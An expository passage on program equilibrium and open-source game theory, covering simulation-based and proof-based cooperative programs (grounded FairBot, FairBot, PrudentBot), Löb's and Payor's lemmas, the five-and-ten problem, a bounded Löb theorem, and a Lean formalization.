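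When two grounded FairBots meet, each run in the chain has probability ε of being the last, so there are 1/ε runs on average, counting the original program. Conitzer and Oesterheld set ε at 1 per cent, which gives an average of 100 runs. The chance of more than 1,000 runs is then about 1 in 23,000, and the chance that the chain never stops is zero. The last run cooperates, and each run above it copies the one below, up to the original program. Two grounded FairBots therefore cooperate with certainty, even though each cooperates outright only 1 per cent of the time.

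To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player submits grounded FairBot and the other submits a program that defects against it with probability *q*. Grounded FairBot defects only if it runs a simulation and the simulated opponent defects, which happens with probability (1 − ε)*q*. The other player's expected payoff is then

3 × [1 − (1 − ε)*q*] − (1 − *q*) = 2 − (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is less than 2/3, the bracket in the last expression is positive, and any defection lowers the payoff below 2. Cooperating is therefore the best reply, and since grounded FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, the pair is an equilibrium. At exactly 2/3, the other player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Above 2/3, grounded FairBot cooperates outright so often that the other player does better by defecting. At ε = 0.8, a program that always defects gets 2.4.

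The table gives the average payoff to the program in each row when ε is 0.01.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.03 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | 2 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 2 |

Grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, since it loses an average of ε to a defector. Making ε smaller reduces the loss but lengthens the chain in proportion. Grounded FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3. It can't get CliqueBot to cooperate, because CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

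Unlike CliqueBot, it is unaffected by an added space or a different programming language, so long as it can run the other program. Cooper and colleagues add that it works on programs too opaque for anyone to prove much about, such as a large neural network. FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, may fail against such an opponent.

Oesterheld compares grounded FairBot to Tit-for-Tat. The deepest run corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, in which Tit-for-Tat cooperates, and each run above it copies the opponent's move from the round before. He extends the method to other two-player games by turning strategies for the repeated game into programs for the one-shot game, and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies. Two players who will meet only once can therefore get some of the benefits of repeated play by simulating earlier rounds.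 The method works only if a program can't tell a simulated run from the real one, because a program that could tell would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

### What simulation can and cannot reach

Oesterheld's program may never finish when there are three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every run that doesn't stop at once starts two more. Let *f* be the probability that the whole tree of simulations ends. A run cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise ends only if both of its simulations end, so *f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues show that *f* is at most the smaller one when ε is below 1/2. With ε at 1 per cent, the programs would finish only about 1 per cent of the time.

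Simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random, keeps the tree of simulations from growing, and this is enough in some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can copy whichever player it simulated, because a defection hurts everyone and nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues describe a game where this fails because one player can punish either of the others only by taking 3 units of payoff from one and giving them to the other. That player needs to know who defected first, but can't tell from a single simulation whether the simulated player started the defection or was punishing somebody else.

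Their own program sets a maximum depth for its simulations before it runs any. It receives a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one smaller than ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, and gives them the same sequence with some of the opening numbers removed. The simulated programs then get lower counts, so a program that starts with a count of 3 never starts simulations more than three levels deep. It can also use the results of several imaginary rounds, while Oesterheld's program uses only the last.

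These programs can achieve more when they all draw on the same random sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case that is nearly as broad as Tennenholtz's. It shows that simulation can support any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

If each program has its own private sequence, the same range is available, except for those coordinated choices, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since each player gets 3 if the other cooperates and 0 otherwise, minus 1 for cooperating. Simulation can therefore support every deal in the folk theorem's range that gives both players more than 0, without shared randomness.

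It can fall short in other games. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who divide 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Any pirate can try to take 14 and run, but at most two can succeed, in numerical order, and the rest get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire one, the lawyer enforces an even split that leaves everyone with 9 after the fee, whatever the third does.

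Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number too far along the sequence for the simulations to remove. In any one pirate's simulations, the program defects either in every imaginary round or in none, so simulating more rounds reveals nothing more. Each of the other two independently notices a defection with probability at most 3/4. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and a lone lawyer is useless against a defector. The first pirate therefore averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers. Both figures are higher than the 10 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of these programs.

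Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that only run their opponents, without reading their text, cannot support full cooperation among the pirates, provided that the programs don't punish by refusing to halt. By Tennenholtz's theorem, programs that compare texts can support it. In some games, therefore, programs that simulate their opponents are robust to small changes in the text but support less cooperation than programs that compare texts.

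Even with two players, a single simulation may not be enough. In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues use, the first player has $3 and may keep it or send it to the second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player then either returns $4, which is fair, or keeps everything, which is greedy. Suppose the first player's program runs the second player's once and sends the money if that run is fair. A second player who is greedy with probability *q* then expects (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars. At *q* = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 from always being fair. If the first player's program instead runs the other twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sends the money only if both runs are fair, the second player expects (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) dollars. This is never more than $2, so always being fair is the best reply.

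Two distant agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma don't need shared randomness. A larger group whose payoffs don't separate as theirs do would be worse off without it, and no device can send the same random numbers to all its members.

### Trials with real programs

In 2013 a member of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, organised a contest between programs of this kind. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, asked for programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each program would receive its opponent's source code, which it could run, and return C or D.

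The announcement included a sample entry that simulates its opponent playing against one particular program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. The sample avoids the endless chain of simulations because the program that always cooperates simulates nothing. Two copies of the sample cooperate after a couple of steps. But an opponent can easily exploit it by checking for the text of that one cooperative program, cooperating with it, and defecting against all others.

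According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy won the 21-entry tournament with 39 points, ahead of entries with 38 and 36. All three programs ignored the other player's source code and chose at random, though the winner's leaned towards defecting. Some of the other entries used fairly intricate strategies.

This doesn't contradict the theorems. In a program equilibrium, a player can't gain by switching programs if the other player has submitted the matching one, but the entrants had no assurance that their opponents would do so. A one-point margin among 21 programs, several of them random, is also weak evidence that ignoring the code was the better strategy. The contest does show that access to source code isn't enough to make strangers cooperate when they write their programs separately.

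More recent trials have used language models, AI systems trained on text that can also write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time with comments removed and class names masked, and 84 per cent with every name scrambled. This is an easy case, because an opponent that always cooperates doesn't read anybody's code.

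In another experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both players. Each of ten runs had ten matches, and between matches each player saw the other's last program. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they then moved towards simple strategies like Tit-for-Tat. Every match lasted ten rounds, so ordinary reciprocity could explain the cooperation, which makes the experiment weak evidence about one-shot games.

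In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write and revise one player's program after reading the other's. The pairs quickly reached the best outcome in three coordination games, but their results were unstable in a task where two agents gather food together. The players shared an interest in the outcome of every task, so neither had an incentive to defect.

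### The missing handover

A distant agent has no referee to show it its partner's code or guarantee that the partner will run that code. It would have to infer the program, probably only in part. An agent running CliqueBot would need every character of its partner's program, while for one running grounded FairBot, an error would matter only if it changed what the simulated partner does.

The handover also made the player's choice of program a cause of the other program's behaviour. Suppose instead that a distant civilisation works out what program its partner is likely to run, and acts on the result. If the partner then switches to a program that defects, the distant civilisation never reads the new program, so its conclusion doesn't change. A causal decision theorist would make the switch and gain 1. To have a reason not to switch, the partner would have to treat its choice of program as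 evidence of what the other side has concluded, which is acausal reasoning again.

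## Cooperation by mutual proof

A program that decides by comparing its partner's text with its own doesn't cooperate with any partner written differently, and one that decides by running its partner loses a little to defectors. FairBot avoids both problems by cooperating if and only if it finds a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it.

Patrick LaVictoire recounts that Vladimir Slepnev described this algorithm on LessWrong in 2010. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, LaVictoire and colleagues, 2014) built a general theory of such programs. Because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends, the paper treats each agent as a sentence of arithmetic. FairBot cooperates if "PA has a proof that the opponent cooperates" is true, and defects if it is false. A real program would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches,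 and Critch (2016) showed that cooperation can survive such a limit.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates if there is a proof that the other cooperates, and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate. The rule alone seems to allow mutual defection too, since each FairBot might fail to find a proof because the other had failed.

### Löb's theorem

Write φ → ψ for "if φ, then ψ" and φ ↔ ψ for "φ if and only if ψ". The theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is:

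If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Anyone who trusts PA will accept □φ → φ for every sentence φ, since it means only that φ is true if PA proves it. But by Löb's theorem, PA itself proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

The argument relies on three facts about □:

- Necessitation: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A machine can check the proof of φ, and PA can reproduce that check.
- Distribution: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Putting a proof of φ → ψ together with a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
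- Internal necessitation: PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation carried out inside PA.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel coding lets logicians construct a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → φ), so that L amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. PA can then prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
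2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, by assumption.
7. □L → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, because line 7 is what L amounts to.
9. □L, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 5 show that if L is provable, then φ is provable. By the assumption, if L is provable, then φ is true. L is equivalent to this last statement, so PA proves L, and φ follows.

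Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. Since ⊥ is false, □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA doesn't prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, then it proves a contradiction.

### Two FairBots

Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". From the two programs, PA can prove A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. It can then prove the following:

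1. □B → A, and □A → B.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and each get 2. Barasz and colleagues point out that this derivation depends only on what the programs do. The two FairBots can therefore be written in different programming languages and, to some extent, even use different axioms.

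Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are not symmetrical, even though both looked consistent. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, but to prove that a FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so by proving that any statement is unprovable, PA would in effect prove its own consistency.

Suppose a program instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two of these programs defect against each other and get 0 each, although their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The proof is the same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

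FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. It cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, and everything a sound system proves is true. A program that defects against FairBot therefore gets 0, and one that cooperates gets at most 2. Two FairBots get 2 each, so neither player gains by switching programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

The argument also applies when FairBot plays against grounded FairBot, which usually simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. Grounded FairBot always cooperates if FairBot cooperates with it, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that grounded FairBot will. A proof that grounded FairBot cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, which would make grounded FairBot cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

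### PrudentBot

CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 2, although it would have gotten 3 by defecting.

LaVictoire argues against feeling obliged to repay a partner that helps unconditionally. Any natural process that doesn't predict an agent's actions behaves like CooperateBot or DefectBot, he notes, and nobody owes concessions to a rock for not falling on them. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but didn't. The person with the cold could "repay" the virus by going out and infecting their friends. If the agent cared about its partner's welfare, the payoffs would already include that, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

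PrudentBot is their improvement on FairBot. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the check against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does.

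FairBot passes the check against DefectBot only because PrudentBot uses PA+1 for it. FairBot defects against DefectBot if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom and can therefore prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that this proof exists. The remaining condition is the same as between two FairBots, that each cooperates if PA proves the other does, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate by the same reasoning.

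The payoffs to the program in each row are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, but it does worse against some other opponents. A reader of LaVictoire's announcement proposed a ladder of programs that imitate Tit-for-Tat. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates how its opponent would play against the level below and copies that move. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot gets 0 from level 1 up. FairBot gets 2 at every level, because it cooperates with level 0, so level 1 cooperates with it, and so on up the ladder.

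An opponent can also be trustworthy without PrudentBot being able to prove it. A comment on *is there only one fairbot* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The program cooperates with itself and is unexploitable if PA is sound. But PrudentBot defects against it, because PrudentBot makes its second check in PA+1, which is too weak to prove that the program defects against DefectBot. A version of PrudentBot that made this check in a stronger system would cooperate with the program and still be safe.

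### Modal agents and how to compute their outcomes

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements are provable. These statements describe how the opponent acts towards the agent itself and towards a fixed list of simpler agents, such as DefectBot. If an opponent's source code changes but its provable behaviour does not, a modal agent treats it the same way. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it compares source code.

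PrudentBot's second check concerns how its opponent treats a third party, and some check of this kind is necessary. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. Since the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates with it. CooperateBot does too, so the agent has no way to tell them apart.

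The rules of two modal agents form a set of equations in which each agent's action depends on what is provable about the other. A theorem of provability logic, the logic of □, guarantees that such equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. One can find it by working up through levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □φ counts as true if φ is true at every lower level. Every □φ therefore counts as true at level 0, which has no levels below it. The values eventually stop changing, and these final values give the agents' actual actions. PA proves a statement of this kind if it is true at every level, and PA+1 proves it if it is true at every level from 1 up.

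The table shows PrudentBot's match against FairBot, then the same match with a variant of PrudentBot that uses PA for both checks. C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against FairBot | FairBot against the variant | The variant against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | C | D |
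| 2 | D | C | C | D | D |
| 3 | D | C | C | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where everything counts as provable, and defects from level 1 on. PrudentBot's check in PA+1 excludes level 0, so FairBot passes it. The variant's check includes level 0, so FairBot fails it and the variant defects at level 1. Because of that defection, FairBot defects against the variant from level 2 on. Without PA+1, both players therefore get 0 instead of 2.

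Two contributors to the 2014 paper wrote a program that computes such outcomes and used it to check the paper's results. *A primer on provability logic* notes that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take exponentially long as the formulas grow. The formulas for simple agents are short enough that this matters little.

No modal agent is best against every opponent, because some opponents reward perverse behaviour. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They also describe a family of slower versions of FairBot that rely on ever stronger consistency assumptions. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot can reach mutual cooperation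 with only finitely many of them.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem proves that two FairBots cooperate, but its proof depends on the peculiar sentence L, which has nothing to do with the game. James Payor found a lemma that does without it:

If PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*.

Andrew Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, takes *x* to be "everyone in the group cooperates". He reads □*x* → *x* as a statement that the group is trustworthy, since it means that if the group can prove it will cooperate, then it will. Suppose that each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. Then □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* holds, and PA can prove the following:

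1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), by logic alone.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch's earlier post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, compares this six-line proof with one of about 18 lines that first establishes Löb's theorem. It also applies the lemma to three agents. If each agent looked directly for a proof about the other two, the argument would involve one agent's reasoning about another's reasoning about the third's reasoning.

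For two players, *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives the argument in plain words. One player betrays another if it defects even though there is a proof that the other cooperates. A fair player is one that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. If a fair player has a proof that its opponent cooperates, it can also prove that the opponent won't betray it, because betrayal requires defecting. It therefore cooperates, so a fair player never betrays anyone. An opponent that is also fair can prove this and cooperate.

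As *is there only one fairbot* explains, this fair player takes the same actions as FairBot against every opponent, by the theorem that such equations have only one solution. Payor's lemma therefore makes the proof of cooperation shorter and easier to follow, but it doesn't enlarge the set of programs FairBot cooperates with.

The difference between Löb's proof and Payor's may matter more when agents are uncertain. If □φ means "φ has a probability above 90 per cent", distribution fails in general. For example, when φ and φ → ψ each have a probability of 95 per cent, the probability of ψ may be only 90 per cent, which is not above the threshold. Löb's proof applies distribution to an implication that may itself be uncertain. Payor's proof applies it only to line 1, which is certain, and if φ → ψ is certain, ψ is at least as probable as φ. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* uses this to show that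 the lemma holds when □ stands for high probability. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* extends it to a logic whose statements can mention their own probabilities, although its author later called the framing somewhat confused.

### Agents that choose by proof

FairBot follows a fixed rule, and its program defines what "cooperate" means. Why would a distant agent whose program nobody will read choose to behave like FairBot?

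An agent might reach the same behaviour by a more general procedure. It starts with a description of its situation, including its own program and its partner's. It searches all proofs up to some length for statements of the form "if I do this, I get that", then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. *comparing payor and loeb* describes a procedure of this kind as a generalisation of Löbian cooperation.

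Against an exact copy, the agent can prove that its partner's output will match its own, because both run the same program on the same input. It therefore proves "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 0", so it cooperates. This is the conclusion of acausal reasoning, reached through a theorem instead of a link between probabilities. Against CooperateBot, the agent proves that cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 3, so it defects, as PrudentBot does.

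Suppose the agent's partner is FairBot. If the agent cooperates, a complete record of its run amounts to a proof that it cooperates. FairBot, whose search has no limit, finds a proof and cooperates too. The agent can work through this argument in PA before deciding, so it proves "if I cooperate, I get 2". It can't prove that defecting brings 3. If it did, it would defect, FairBot would defect in return, and PA would have proved a false statement. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it has no rule about fairness.

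A causal decision theorist can accept all these theorems and still object that the agent doesn't affect its copy, the same objection they would make to any acausal reasoning. The procedure also treats the logical "if" as a guide to what would happen under each choice, which can go wrong even without copies or predictors.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it will get whichever one it takes. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes the $5 note, the statement "if it takes the $10 note, it gets nothing" is true.

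Suppose the agent acts as soon as it has proved a payoff for each action, without completing its search. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 note it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 note it gets nothing", and suppose the agent looks for a proof of S before anything else. If S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5 note. The first half of S is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half because it never takes the $10 note. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves S, so the agent takes the $5 note.

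PA is sound, so S is true. The proof is spurious only as a reason for the agent's choice, since S is true only because the agent acts on it.

The same mistake can prevent cooperation between copies. Let T be "if I defect I get 0, and if I cooperate I get −1". An agent that proves T first will defect. Its copy then defects too, so defecting does give 0, and the claim about cooperating is true because the agent never cooperates. PA therefore proves □T → T, and hence proves T by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that leads two FairBots to cooperate. Both copies defect and get 0 each, when they could have cooperated and got 2 each.

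A designer could build such an agent by accident. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev considers an environment program that runs a long calculation before rewarding the better action. The calculation lengthens the genuine proof that this action is better. The spurious proof doesn't need to cover that part of the program, so its length stays about the same. An agent that first considers the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

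### Proposed repairs

According to a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the problem comes from using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", as in "if I were to take the other note". On this view, the method's limits are expected, and the remedy is to treat "if" differently. Decision theorists have not agreed on how to do this when the agent's own program appears elsewhere in the world.

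Another repair makes the agent occasionally act at random, so that it sometimes takes each action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers this for agents that rely on logical inductors, which set probabilities for unproved statements as if traders were betting on them. A trader can bet that an action the agent never takes would turn out badly and lose nothing, because the bet counts only if the agent takes that action. Random choices expose such a trader to losses.

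But random choices can also hide the connection between copies. Suppose two copies normally defect, but each independently cooperates at random 1 per cent of the time. When one cooperates, the other nearly always defects, so cooperating brings −0.97 on average and defecting brings 0.03. Agents that learned from these results would keep defecting.

A third proposal, in the comments on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, is to leave the agent's own source code out of its axioms. The agent then can't work out which action it will take, so it can't make the argument for □S → S, and it takes the $10 note. But the commenter notes that this restores a sharp boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. An agent that doesn't know its own program can't recognise a copy of it in its partner, so it loses the reason to cooperate that proof was supposed to provide.

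A rule called "playing chicken with the universe" lets the agent keep its source code. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. Suppose PA proved "if the agent takes the $10 note, it gets nothing". PA also proves that taking the note brings $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the note. On finding that proof, the agent would take the note, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, the agent therefore never finds the spurious proof, provided that its search for proofs about its own action reaches far enough.

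An agent that finishes its search for proofs before choosing the action with the highest proved payoff gets similar protection without a special rule. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action brings any payoff, however large, so it would take the action. It can still choose badly when the proof of an action's actual payoff is too long for it to find.

Both designs work only because the agent can't prove, within its own limit on proof length, what it is about to do. To prove what the agent will do, a partner has to search through longer proofs than the agent does. FairBot can do this when its search has no limit, but two agents with limits can't each search further than the other.

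## Proofs of limited length

An unlimited search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends, so a real agent needs a proof budget, the maximum length of the proofs it searches. Bounded FairBot searches all proofs of at most *k* symbols. It cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

Two unlimited FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, but a limit on proof length seems to break that argument. Bounded FairBot cooperates with its copy only if some proof of at most *k* symbols shows that the copy cooperates. The copy cooperates only if its own search through proofs of at most *k* symbols succeeds. The obvious way to prove what a program does is to write out its run, but a record of that search would be much longer than *k* symbols. For example, an alphabet of 20 symbols allows about 10¹³⁰ different texts of 100 symbols. So it seems that neither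 program could find a short enough proof, and both would defect.

### A bounded form of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem doesn't hold if we simply replace □ with □ₖ. For any fixed *k*, PA proves □ₖφ → φ for every sentence φ, even a false one. If φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols, PA proves φ. Otherwise, PA proves that □ₖφ is false by ruling out each of the finitely many candidate proofs. So if proving □ₖφ → φ were enough to prove φ, PA would prove every sentence.

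Critch found a version that works, later published in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). It treats *k* as a variable and requires one proof that covers every large *k* at once. Let φ[*k*] be a formula that mentions a number *k*. In the form needed here, the theorem is:

If the system proves that □ₖφ[*k*] → φ[*k*] for every *k* above some *k*₁, then there is a *k*₂ such that φ[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* symbols for every *k* above *k*₂.

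The theorem rests on four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number *k* in about log *k* symbols. PA's basic notation can't do this, because it writes a million as a million S's followed by 0. A proof that merely mentioned its own budget would exceed it. In binary, a million takes 20 digits.
- It can abbreviate long expressions.
- If a statement has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that fact in a number of symbols proportional to ℓ.

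The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem while keeping count of symbols. Let *g* stand for (log *k*)², which is much smaller than *k* but grows faster than log *k*. Let L[*k*] be a sentence that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most *g* symbols, then φ[*k*]". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L[*k*] has a proof of at most *g* symbols. Checking that proof inside the system and combining the result with L[*k*] itself gives a proof of φ[*k*]. Because *g* is so small, the whole proof has fewer than *k* symbols once *k* is large. By the theorem's premise, φ[*k*] is then true.
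2. Step 1 shows that if L[*k*] has a proof of at most *g* symbols, then φ[*k*]. This is what L[*k*] amounts to, so the system has proved L[*k*] for every large *k*. A single proof covers all these cases, so it has some fixed length. Applying it to a particular *k* adds only a multiple of log *k* symbols, and the total is less than *g* once *k* is large.
3. L[*k*] therefore does have a proof of at most *g* symbols, and φ[*k*] follows for every large *k*. Again, a single proof covers all these cases and applying it to a particular *k* adds little, so φ[*k*] has a proof of fewer than *k* symbols.

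The proof stays short because it establishes facts about the search without including every step. As the budget grows, the search becomes enormously longer, but the proof only needs to contain a slightly longer number.

To apply the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, let φ[*k*] be "bounded FairBot with budget *k* cooperates with its copy". If this sentence has a proof of at most *k* symbols, the program finds it and cooperates. The system can prove this implication for every *k* at once from the program's definition, so the premise of the theorem holds. Both searches therefore succeed for every *k* above *k*₂, so the two programs cooperate and get 2 each.

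Critch also proves that different programs can cooperate, even with different budgets, if both budgets are large enough and each grows fast enough with the length of the opponent's program. The budget has to grow with length because a proof about a program has to identify that program. An agent with a fixed budget could fail to cooperate with a trustworthy partner just because the partner's program is too long.

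### How large the budget must be

The theorem establishes that *k*₂ exists but doesn't give its value. If *k* is too small, two bounded FairBots may both fail to find a proof, in which case they defect, get 0 each, and miss the gains from cooperation. If the proof system is sound, they can't be exploited at any *k*, so they never risk a loss of 1.

Levine poses an open problem for mathematicians, asking how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need, given a proof of □P → P with *k* symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard system, would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He also asks for an explicit threshold above which two copies of bounded FairBot cooperate. As a first experiment, he suggests running the proof searches for two specific agents in a weak proof system and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate. Repeating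 this for many pairs would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions.

Levine says that to find the threshold, one should establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and then use "the repaired cooperation argument". His statement of the problem does not explain what needed repair. The most likely candidate is a gap in the counting of symbols. Step 1 above relies on the number of symbols needed to check a proof staying below *k* once *k* is large. This has to be provable in the system, not just true, because the whole argument takes place inside the system, and some true statements about how fast functions grow have no proof in PA. "Internal domination" would be a natural name for the missing step, but Levine's wording would also fit a flaw in the later step from the theorem to the game.

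The survey refers readers to an online repository for the problems' full context. According to Lionel Levine, the language models Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of its open problems while he was writing the survey. That is a reason to check the problem's wording against Critch's proof before building on it.

If the missing step is the one described here, it does not undermine the result for ordinary systems. When the work needed for checking is a power of log *k*, PA can easily prove that *k* eventually exceeds it. For any particular system, someone still has to show that the work has this form and that the system can prove it does.

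### A particular system, checked by machine

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Colomban Duclaux, Riccardo Formenti and colleagues, supplies this for one system, which is PA with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect" and an axiom about them. Critch's theorem covers any system that meets his assumptions, whereas Duclaux and colleagues prove what they need about this one system.

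The hardest part was the assumption about checking proofs. They show that if a statement has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using a number of symbols bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. The system itself proves that this bound always holds, as the argument requires. The bound is much weaker than the one Critch assumed, which is proportional to ℓ, but it is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log *k*.

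Critch's argument is of little help in finding a practical threshold. Suppose L[*k*] has a proof of exactly (log₂ *k*)² symbols and checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes ℓ¹⁶ symbols. The check then takes (log₂ *k*)³² symbols, which stays below *k* only once *k* exceeds 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The true threshold may be far lower, since this calculation reflects only what the method of proof guarantees. An agent also wouldn't have to search every text up to its budget, because it could look first for a proof built on Critch's argument and stop when it found one.

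Duclaux and colleagues did the work in Lean 4, a proof assistant. People write definitions and proofs in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of those lines are for the polynomial bound, which suggests how much detail the original assumption left out.

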